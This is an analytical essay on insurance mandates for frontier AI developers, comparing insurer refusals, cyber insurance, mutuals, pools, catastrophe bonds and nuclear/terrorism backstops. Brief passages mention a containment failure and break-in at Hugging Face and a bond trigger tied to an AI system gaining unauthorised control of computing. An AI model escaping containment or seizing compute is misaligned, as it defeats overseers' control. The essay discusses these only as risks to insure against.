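In 2012, the United States and its European allies used insurance to keep most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil. Their sanctions cut those cargoes off from the protection and indemnity cover that shipowners' clubs sell. Nearly every major oil terminal requires a ship to have this cover before it can dock. Shipowners had no reason to carry oil they could not deliver, and Iran's exports fell sharply, according to CSIS.

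The episode shows that a lack of cover can have a large effect when a port checks for it. The effect of insurance alone is hard to isolate, because European countries also stopped buying Iranian oil that year and other financial sanctions were in force. Governments had also ordered the withdrawal of cover. If insurers refused by their own choice, the refusal would be less uniform, and one willing insurer can be enough for an activity to continue.

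AI has no obvious equivalent of a port, where officials can check a ship's insurance. A government agency could ask for proof of insurance when a developer registers, as Texas did when producers renewed their licences. Cloud companies could ask for it before renting out large numbers of chips, and business customers before buying an AI agent. But once a developer puts a model's weights online, anyone can copy them without showing proof of insurance.

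Developers could also move an activity to a company that the mandate doesn't reach. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that American oil and gas wells change hands often, and that the wells earning least are especially likely to go to firms with lower revenue. After a transfer, wells produce about as much as similar wells but are less likely to be plugged. Their data came from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). Some of these sales may be legitimate ways to save money, since a small operator may run an old well more cheaply.

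This is the opposite of what happened in Texas, where wells moved to larger firms when the state introduced its bonds. The difference suggests that owners move risky assets to wherever they expect to pay least for the damage. An AI developer might put a new agent business in a subsidiary with $5 million in the bank, or license a model to a start-up that falls below the statute's revenue threshold. Legislators could make this harder by counting affiliates' revenue and computing together, and by keeping the original developer responsible for its model. Moving abroad would be harder to prevent, but a developer that wants American customers would gain little by moving if the mandate applied to everyone who sells to them.

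### Weights, agents and larger training runs

No insurer has yet refused cover under an AI insurance mandate, so the following predictions rest on how each activity earns money and what an insurer could observe.

Developers seem most likely to give up releasing the weights of their best models. If an insurer regrets covering an agent, it can demand changes and the developer can switch the agent off, but nobody can recall released weights. Users can also strip out safeguards with further training, and a release in the first year could lead to claims for many years afterwards. An insurer would naturally respond with a large surcharge or a refusal, and the release may bring in little revenue to pay the surcharge.

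The developer might keep the model closed for a year while it collects evidence about misuse, or release a weaker version. Much also depends on liability law. If courts decided that a developer does not owe damages for what other people do with its weights, insurers would have little reason to object to the release, however much harm it caused.

Developers are more likely to keep autonomous agents, with restrictions, because agents earn money and insurers can observe how they work. An insurer could ask for logs of each agent's actions, limits on spending, human approval for irreversible steps, and a way to shut agents down. Weil blames weakened safeguards and failed containment for the July break-in at Hugging Face, and an insurer could require stronger containment before covering similar tests. Some conditions would be less effective in practice than they appear. For example, a person who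 must approve 300 actions a day may soon approve them without reading them.

For a much larger training run, the premium would hardly matter. A developer that meets the FRONTIER Act's highest spending threshold, $10 billion over three years, spends an average of more than $3 billion a year. The $40 million premium from the earlier pricing example is little more than 1 percent of that, and doubling it would not change the decision to train.

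A refusal could delay the training run, though. Under the new assessment that Weil proposes, the insurer would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. It might cover training in a secure facility first and decide about deployment after testing the model. If a refusal left billions of dollars of chips idle, the developer would be under great pressure to find a more lenient insurer.

If only one or two insurers were willing to cover frontier developers, their refusal to cover an activity would work much like a government ban on it. CSIS admits some discomfort with private companies setting public safety standards, since voters cannot remove them and the law does not require them to consider anyone's losses but their own. CSIS answers that legislation has often come too late or not at all. But an insurance mandate is itself legislation, so lawmakers could also give developers a right to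 appeal a refusal or require insurers to explain it.

### The lesson from cyber insurance

This assumes that insurers can tell which activities are dangerous. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that insurers mostly can't, and they cite cyber insurance as a precedent.

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss expanding the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, and then offer lower premiums to customers that adopted them. Insurers could also update their requirements every year, much faster than Congress could pass a law.

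The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff find that it did little for security. Companies often kept attacks secret, so insurers had poor data, and attackers changed their methods as defences improved. Insurers' questionnaires also missed a lot. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Brokers and customers pushed for light checks, and an insurer that asked too much could lose business to a rival. Most insurers relied on revenue and industry as proxies for risk, so companies were not rewarded for better security.

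Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder, because the systems are more complex and experts agree less about which safeguards work. They cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13 percent of companies reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those companies lacked access controls for their AI systems. The figures suggest that insurers could do some good simply by requiring access controls, but it is hard to say how much without knowing how many of the companies that reported no breach also lacked them.

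Trout replies that even crude premiums slow the race to expand, because they rise with deployment and make developers pay now for the cost of future accidents. Trout also thinks they would give the whole industry more reason to show that its technology is safe.

The first half of the reply is convincing, since the flat charge reduced damage by a fifth in the example of the 10,000 agents. But the collective incentive looks much weaker. If eight developers pay the same premium, based on their average risk, a developer that cuts its expected losses by $10 million lowers its own premium by only $1.25 million, and the other seven share the remaining $8.75 million in savings.

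Frontier developers would pay much larger premiums than ordinary cyber customers, which supports Trout's argument. An insurer that collects $20,000 from a small business cannot spend weeks testing its network, but one that collects $30 million from a developer can afford a team of specialists. But with only eight possible customers, the insurer would also lose far more if an intrusive inspection drove one away. A single insurer for the whole industry would not face that risk.

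Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only regulation in advance, such as compulsory audits and incident reports, is likely to change how developers protect their models. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about fuel tanks. They find that small owners escape fines by going bankrupt and ignore safety rules, and that insurance can succeed where fines and rules fail. The number of firms may explain part of the disagreement. Regulators struggle to monitor thousands of petrol stations, but they could monitor a dozen AI developers closely. The case for relying on insurers instead of regulators is therefore weaker for frontier AI than for fuel tanks, though there is still a case for using both.

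### Reducing harm or reducing legal exposure

A liability insurer loses money when its customer has to pay damages, which doesn't happen every time the customer causes harm. The insurer can therefore save money by preventing accidents or by making it harder for victims to win lawsuits.

Suppose an insurer expects to pay $15 million a year for a developer's accidents and has $2 million to spend on reducing that figure. Better monitoring would prevent a fifth of the accidents and save $3 million. Legal advice on keeping damaging evidence out of court would defeat two-fifths of the claims and save $6 million. The insurer makes more money by paying for the legal advice, even though it doesn't make the public any safer.

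Trout writes that after an attack, lawyers supplied by cyber insurers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The company then learned less about how to prevent the next attack. Legal costs gave insurers a reason to do this. In a 2015 Ponemon Institute study cited by Schwarcz and Wolff, companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs after a data breach, more than the $990,000 they spent on detecting and investigating it. Schwarcz and Wolff warn that AI insurers could likewise require symbolic safeguards that look good in court. A developer might also avoid a useful safety test because a bad result would help a future plaintiff.

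Trout proposes changing the law so that victims would not have to prove negligence. Hiding evidence of negligence would then be worth much less to an insurer, and the $2 million would be more likely to go on monitoring. Trout cites workers' compensation, which made American employers responsible for injuries at work from the 1910s. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices were also changing for other reasons, so insurers don't deserve all the credit for the decline. Even if victims did not have to prove fault, lawyers could still dispute many other questions, such as whether the AI model caused the harm.

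Transparency rules are the other remedy. Trout, Schwarcz and Wolff all support them, and so does the fuel tank evidence. Owners who failed to report a suspected leak faced federal penalties of $11,000 a day, and inspectors visited about a third of the tanks in Michigan and Illinois each year. A private insurer could also cancel an owner's cover for hiding an earlier leak. Because owners had so little to gain from hiding leaks, they and their insurers had more reason to prevent them. A mandate for AI developers without similar reporting rules would probably achieve less than Michigan did.

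### Is a slower developer a sign of success?

Weil writes that if a developer has to slow down or change direction because it can't afford the premium, that is "the system working". If the premium equals the harm an activity is likely to cause, and the activity can't earn enough to pay it, the activity probably does more harm than good. The Texas results fit this view fairly well. The worst operators left, better ones took over most of the production, and Boomhower judged that some of the activity that ended may have cost society more than it was worth.

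But a premium covers more than expected harm. In the earlier pricing example, a $40 million premium consisted of $15 million for expected losses, $12 million for capital and expenses, and a $13 million ambiguity loading. Suppose it covers a single activity that earns $35 million. The developer gives up the activity because the premium exceeds what it earns, even though it earns $8 million more than its expected losses and the capital and expenses needed to insure them.

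Weil would reply that the developer can reduce the loading by letting the insurer see more. That is a fair answer if the developer is being secretive, but much less so if nobody knows how to test a new kind of model, because even an open and careful developer would then pay the loading because the whole field lacks that knowledge. The loading would do the most harm to safe but unfamiliar work, possibly including new safety methods.

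Premiums can also be too low. Suppose the same activity has an additional 0.1 percent annual chance of causing $50 billion of harm. That adds $50 million a year to expected harm, but only $500,000 to the expected cost of a $500 million policy. A developer could easily pay the premium on an activity that earns $45 million and still does more harm than good. Weil accepts that insurance has this limit.

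The hardest cases are activities that mostly benefit other people. Suppose releasing a model's weights would be worth $5 million to the developer and $100 million to the researchers and small companies that could use them for free, with expected harm of $20 million. If the premium were $30 million, the developer would keep the weights private, and everyone else would lose far more than the premium. Lawmakers could pay part of the premium for such releases, but developers would still need to pay more for riskier ones. Otherwise the subsidy would repeat the mistake of the state tank funds, which charged the owner of a rusting tank the same $100 as everyone else.

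## Who would provide cover when private insurers withdraw?

An insurance mandate becomes a ban if no insurer will sell the required cover. Suppose a statute requires $500 million of cover for catastrophes, but the most any developer can buy is $300 million. All eight developers in the earlier examples would break the law by continuing to work, regardless of how safe they were or how much they would pay. The shortage might be unrelated to AI, since insurers also reduce the cover they offer after hurricanes.

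US nuclear law requires operators to buy the most private insurance available, as the Substack newsletter aashishreddy explains, so it cannot require more insurance than the market offers. But if insurers offer little, operators need to buy only that amount, and someone else has to cover the larger losses. For AI, that could be the other developers, insurers compelled to provide cover, investors or taxpayers.

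### Nuclear insurance since 1957

In the 1950s, private insurers declined to cover commercial nuclear power on their own. They formed pools that could offer $60 million per plant, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added up to $500 million from the federal government, which charged operators a fee. The act also capped liability for each accident at the combined $560 million.

In 1975, Congress began to replace the government's share with money from the industry. If an accident costs more than the private policy covers, every operator now owes an assessment for each of its reactors, even if it had nothing to do with the accident.

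The private policy now covers $500 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company with insurers and researchers from AI developers, puts the industry's layer at about $13 billion. That figure seems to predate a 2023 inflation adjustment, which raised the maximum assessment to about $158 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the layer now totals roughly $15 billion. Operators would pay at most about $25 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

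The report describes the government as the third layer, but for large reactors the act no longer guarantees a fixed federal sum. It caps liability at roughly the total of the first two layers and commits Congress to consider what further compensation victims need. In 2024, Congress extended the act to the end of 2065.

The 1979 Three Mile Island accident cost the insurance pools about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, well within the private layer. Operators have never had to pay an assessment, so nobody knows how smoothly the second layer would work.

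Copying that layer for AI would be harder because there are so few developers. Eight developers would each have to promise about $1.9 billion to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion. A developer with $50 million in revenue could not pay that much, though Anthropic could.

### A mutual owned by the developers

In September 2026, Dattani, Trout and Kvist proposed in Lawfare that frontier developers insure each other through a mutual and review each other's incidents. Their reason is that most court cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, and experts seldom get to investigate what went wrong.

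Benjamin Franklin founded a fire mutual in Philadelphia in 1752 that encouraged brick construction and better firefighting equipment, according to Trout and colleagues. LawAI explains that an insurer might promote such measures when homeowners would not, because a fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, and an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood saves money on all of them.

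Suppose a new monitoring tool costs $10 million a year and would reduce each of eight developers' expected losses by $3 million a year. No developer would buy it alone. A mutual that covered all eight would reduce its expected losses by $24 million a year, so it would buy the tool and give it to all of them.

Members of a mutual pay for its losses, first through premiums and then, if the rules allow it, through extra contributions. If eight members share a $500 million loss equally, each pays $62.5 million. The developer that caused the accident therefore bears only an eighth of the insured loss, which weakens its incentive to be careful but gives the other seven a reason to watch it. The mutual can restore some of the incentive to be careful by charging riskier members more.

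A mutual's pool is only as large as its membership. At the $40 million premium from the earlier pricing example, eight members would pay in $320 million in the first year, less than the cost of a single full loss, so the mutual would need starting capital or reinsurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that it work with reinsurers but not expect them to supply most of the money. After a loss, though, the mutual could recover the cost over several years, as the nuclear insurers can, provided its safest members could not leave for captives.

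Leung and colleagues mention that developers could form a risk retention group, a liability insurer owned by its members. Such a group can cover frequent losses itself and buy outside cover for large ones. They think this suits industries whose members face similar risks. That is a fair description of the leading developers, but a start-up's risks are less similar to Google's.

Supporters of a mutual often cite Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which nuclear operators founded after Three Mile Island. Trout notes that its members must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares good practice. NEIL is good evidence that companies will accept scrutiny from an insurer they own. But it mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of shutdowns, which operators would have cared about anyway. The shipowners' P&I clubs, which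 insure about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, are a closer match because they cover liability to others.

### Making rivals pay after a catastrophe

Shared residual liability would need no insurer, because the other frontier developers would pay whatever the responsible one could not. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) models it on the state guaranty associations that pay claims when an insurer fails. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from computing power, model size and AI revenue.

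Suppose a developer worth $1 billion, with a $2 billion policy, causes $30 billion of harm. Once its assets and insurance are exhausted, the other developers owe the remaining $27 billion. A rival whose share under the formula is a tenth of that would owe $2.7 billion, which could bankrupt it too and leave the remaining developers with even more to pay.

Friedman expects the threat of such a bill to make developers monitor each other, agree on safety practices and share tools that reduce risk. The scheme could supplement an insurance mandate, in which case the insurance would pay first.

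A developer might be less careful if its rivals pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main reply is that rivals would pay only after the developer had exhausted its own money, so their payments would not protect any of it. Friedman adds that judgment-proof developers already leave the cost to their victims, who cannot supervise them, while rivals would have at least some influence over them.

The second reply is persuasive about who should bear the cost, but the history of nuclear power is a reason to doubt that rivals would act in time. Operators had been liable for each other's accidents since 1975 but set up INPO only after Three Mile Island, four years later. The newsletter aashishreddy credits the assessments with helping to bring INPO about, and they may have, but liability alone had not been enough. Operators can more easily ignore an assessment they may never have to pay than a premium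 due every year.

The proposed formula also shares a weakness with the crude premiums that cyber insurers charge. A developer with more computing power would owe more than one with less, even if its safeguards were much better. Friedman's suggestion would work better if the formula included the results of safety tests.

### Compelling insurers to sell

A joint underwriting association is a pool that insurers must join to do business in a market. The association issues the policies and divides profits and losses among its members, usually in proportion to their other business. American states created these associations for doctors in the 1970s, when many insurers stopped selling malpractice cover. Trout's compulsory pool for AI would be such an association.

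The association would spread losses much more widely than a mutual. An insurer with 4 percent of the relevant market would pay $20 million of a $500 million loss. A $2 billion loss is less than 0.2 percent of American property and casualty insurers' combined surplus. Because the association would have to accept every developer, no developer would have to close for lack of cover.

The main danger is that such an association would charge developers too little, because regulators usually have a say in its rates and developers would press for low ones. If premiums fell short of claims, insurers' other customers, such as shops and hospitals, could end up paying part of the cost of AI accidents, as in the assigned-risk plans for drivers. Low flat rates would also give developers less reason to prevent accidents, as they did for tank owners in the state fuel tank funds.

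No single insurer in the association would have much reason to prevent losses, because an insurer with a 4 percent share gains only $4 for every $100 of losses it prevents. The association would therefore need its own engineers and the power to charge by risk. Insurers could escape a state association by leaving the state. A federal association would be harder to leave, but Congress would have to create it.

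### Selling the risk to investors

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors before a disaster and places it in a separate company, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined disaster happens, that company pays out some or all of the money, and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond ends.

Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil, who wrote the AI Frontiers proposal for such bonds, estimate that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year on average. They would want four to six times that amount on top, as they do for other unfamiliar risks. The coupon would then be

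2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover, or only $70 million to $100 million per developer. Premiums would be about 10 to 14 percent of cover, a higher rate than the 6 to 10 percent that insurers suggested to Trout. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, helped by a mandate, but they offer no detailed forecast.

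The bond would benefit victims because the money is set aside from the start, so payment would not depend on an insurer. The bond also fixes the price for its whole term, often about three years, so a developer would avoid the yearly price jumps of ordinary liability insurance. The price could still jump when the bond expired, since investors who had just lost money might not return.

The bond needs a precise trigger, and Leung and colleagues think the lack of an AI-specific one is what holds these bonds back. Paying when a court awards damages is accurate, but victims may wait years. The bond could instead pay when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of more than a set amount of computing. That is faster, but the event might do no harm, and a disaster might occur without it. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold,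 which avoids arguments about who was responsible but also spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside after a technical failure and releasing it when a court confirms liability.

Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on share prices. An AI disaster would probably lower the price of AI shares at the same time. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could bet against technology shares to protect themselves, which would add to the cost.

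The bonds' coupon would include a surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's safety, to encourage care. Reti and Weil add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than people had assumed. It could also mean that investors didn't understand the product. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes this objection, arguing that developers know far more than the market and that someone must still do the costly work of assessing them. Such bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. They could help cover losses above an insurer's own limit, but a mandate that relied on them alone would probably fail.

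### Terrorism insurance after September 2001

Before the September 11 attacks, insurers generally covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging much for it, much as they now cover AI losses under policies that don't mention AI. The attacks caused about $42 billion of property damage in 2026 dollars, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Insurers then added exclusions, and many borrowers could not meet the insurance requirements in their bank loans. Even without a statutory ban, major building projects stopped and commercial aircraft stayed on the ground because they lacked the cover their contracts required.

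Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, and in return the government pays part of the largest losses. The Treasury must first certify that an attack was terrorism, and insured losses across the industry must exceed $200 million. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government pays 80 percent of losses above the deductible, until total losses reach $100 billion in a year.

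An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of losses from an attack would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government would pay the other $400 million, and could later recover some or all of its spending through a surcharge on commercial policies.

TRIA brought insurers back to the market, and the Treasury certified no attacks in the programme's first two decades. Congress has extended the programme several times. The latest known extension, in 2019, moved the expiry date to the end of 2027. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that industry representatives supported another renewal.

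The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) requires insurers to offer cover but leaves most customers free to decline it. A mandate for AI developers would require them to buy cover without requiring insurers to sell it, so developers could find themselves unable to comply. As it stands, TRIA would help only slightly with AI. It covers cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, so it might apply if terrorists used a model to cause a blackout, but not if an AI agent caused the same blackout by accident.

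The programme could also be used, at very little cost, to have insurers price severe AI risks. The government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes the same exercise for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the Treasury's insurance office choose an AI-enabled attack as one year's scenario. This would not create any cover, but insurers might be less likely to refuse a risk they had already tried to model.

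### A federal backstop for AI

CSIS prefers the nuclear model to TRIA. In its version, private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million of losses, an industry fund would cover losses up to the low tens of billions, and the government would pay only beyond that. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the scheme but wait for incident data and a national map of what insurers exclude before activating it. The law would have to define the kind of model failure it covers, the size of loss that triggers it, and the official who certifies the event. Otherwise, CSIS warns, lawsuits over the trigger could take up the programme's first decade.

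Stetler would use the industry's layer differently, for recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe. Only developers that met safety criteria would be eligible, and the government could update those criteria as the technology changed. The weakness is that private insurers can handle recurring losses better than any other kind. Cover is scarce for losses between a few hundred million dollars and the point where only a government can pay, and the CSIS version puts the industry's money there.

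The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that AI needs a backstop. In a May 2026 piece quoted by CSIS, they wrote that worries about insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", and they expect a dedicated market to grow as cyber insurance did. Their argument is fairly strong for businesses that use chatbots, but much weaker for a mandate with a $2 billion minimum, which could take effect long before such a market matured. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* projects coverage limits in the billions only by 2030, and only if the industry coordinates.

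A government backstop has value even in years when it pays nothing. If there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that the government will have to pay $50 billion, the promise is worth $50 million a year. CSIS overlooks this value when it argues that, if the optimists are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. Developers that got the backstop free would receive a subsidy, and their insurers would have less reason to prevent the largest accidents.

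Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), insurers pay nothing in advance for federal cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the programme "a straight subsidy" and cites evidence that it has reduced precautions. This criticism is more credible because insurers, who would benefit from a subsidy, helped write the report.

Supporters of a backstop argue that the government already insures AI for free, since it would almost certainly step in after a disaster whatever it had said beforehand. An explicit promise of cover would let it charge developers a fee and require security measures. Nuclear operators paid fees for the original federal cover, and the system has earned the government a modest profit. In the example, a fair fee would average about $6 million per developer, and riskier developers should pay more. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified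 tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private evaluator could produce.

A federal backstop may be harder to pass than to design. Leung and colleagues think it could cover more than any other arrangement but has the weakest political prospects in the near term, because no AI disaster has yet created pressure for one. Nuclear power, however, got its backstop before any serious commercial accident, because companies would not build plants without it. AI developers are already building without one, so the pressure might come from an insurance mandate instead.

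The table compares the arrangements under a mandate that covers all frontier developers.

| Arrangement | Who pays after a loss | Pool size | Price swings | Selection | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' mutual | Members, then any reinsurers | Small | Milder, if members must stay | Safe members leave if captives are legal | Good if members inspect each other and pay by risk |
| Joint underwriting association | All participating insurers, and perhaps their customers | Few developers, but very many insurers behind them | Mild, if regulators hold rates steady | Has to take the worst risks | Poor if rates are too low |
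| Shared liability | Rival developers | No fund in advance | No premium, then one huge bill | Nobody can opt out | Depends on rivals acting before a disaster |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Adds capital, but separate bonds don't pool risks | Fixed for the term, then possibly sharp | Developers with hidden problems gain most | Depends on a good safety index |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers, above a set level | Takes the largest losses out of the private pool | Reduces panic after a disaster | Depends on the layers below | Poor unless developers pay for it |

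These arrangements can be combined. A mutual could cover the first few hundred million dollars, sell part of its risk through bonds, and rely on assessments and then the government for anything larger.

### Rivals in the same insurer

Members of a mutual insurer would have to trust competitors with information about their failures. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, members reviewing the incident would want to know how OpenAI's containment worked and why it failed. OpenAI might reasonably fear that this information would help Google or anyone suing OpenAI.

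Friedman points out that large American law firms jointly own mutual insurers even though they compete for clients and hold their clients' secrets. An AI mutual could employ its own engineers to inspect each member and share only the lessons with the others. That would protect most trade secrets, but with so few members, they would probably guess whose accident each lesson came from.

Developers who cooperate through a mutual could also face antitrust claims. If eight of them agreed to delay a kind of model, customers could accuse them of conspiring to limit competition. Friedman thinks that genuine cooperation on safety would probably survive in court, because judges weigh its benefits against the harm to competition, but recommends that the statute include an explicit exemption. The exemption would need limits, because established developers could otherwise vote for standards that a new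 competitor could not afford to meet. Under a mandate, refusing that competitor membership would put it out of business. Legislators could require the mutual to admit anyone who meets published standards and let rejected applicants appeal to a regulator.

A single insurer could also overcharge. In the 2024 paper on nuclear power, Trout suggests that government could regulate the insurer's premiums or encourage developers to insure themselves through a mutual. High premiums would harm members of a mutual less because they own the surplus. Regulating premiums is riskier, because if the regulator kept them too low, the insurer would underprice risk as the fuel tank funds did.

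The opposite worry is that a mutual will set low standards because they save all its owners money. One case involving the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) offers some reassurance. When a utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout cites this as proof of INPO's power.

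An AI mutual is less certain to do the same. In INPO's early years, most nuclear operators were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they lost little by helping each other. They also feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them, and a federal regulator could close their plants. AI developers share some of that fear, but they compete fiercely, and no American agency yet has comparable power over them. A mutual would be most likely to discipline its members if reinsurers had money at stake and a regulator could see its inspection reports.
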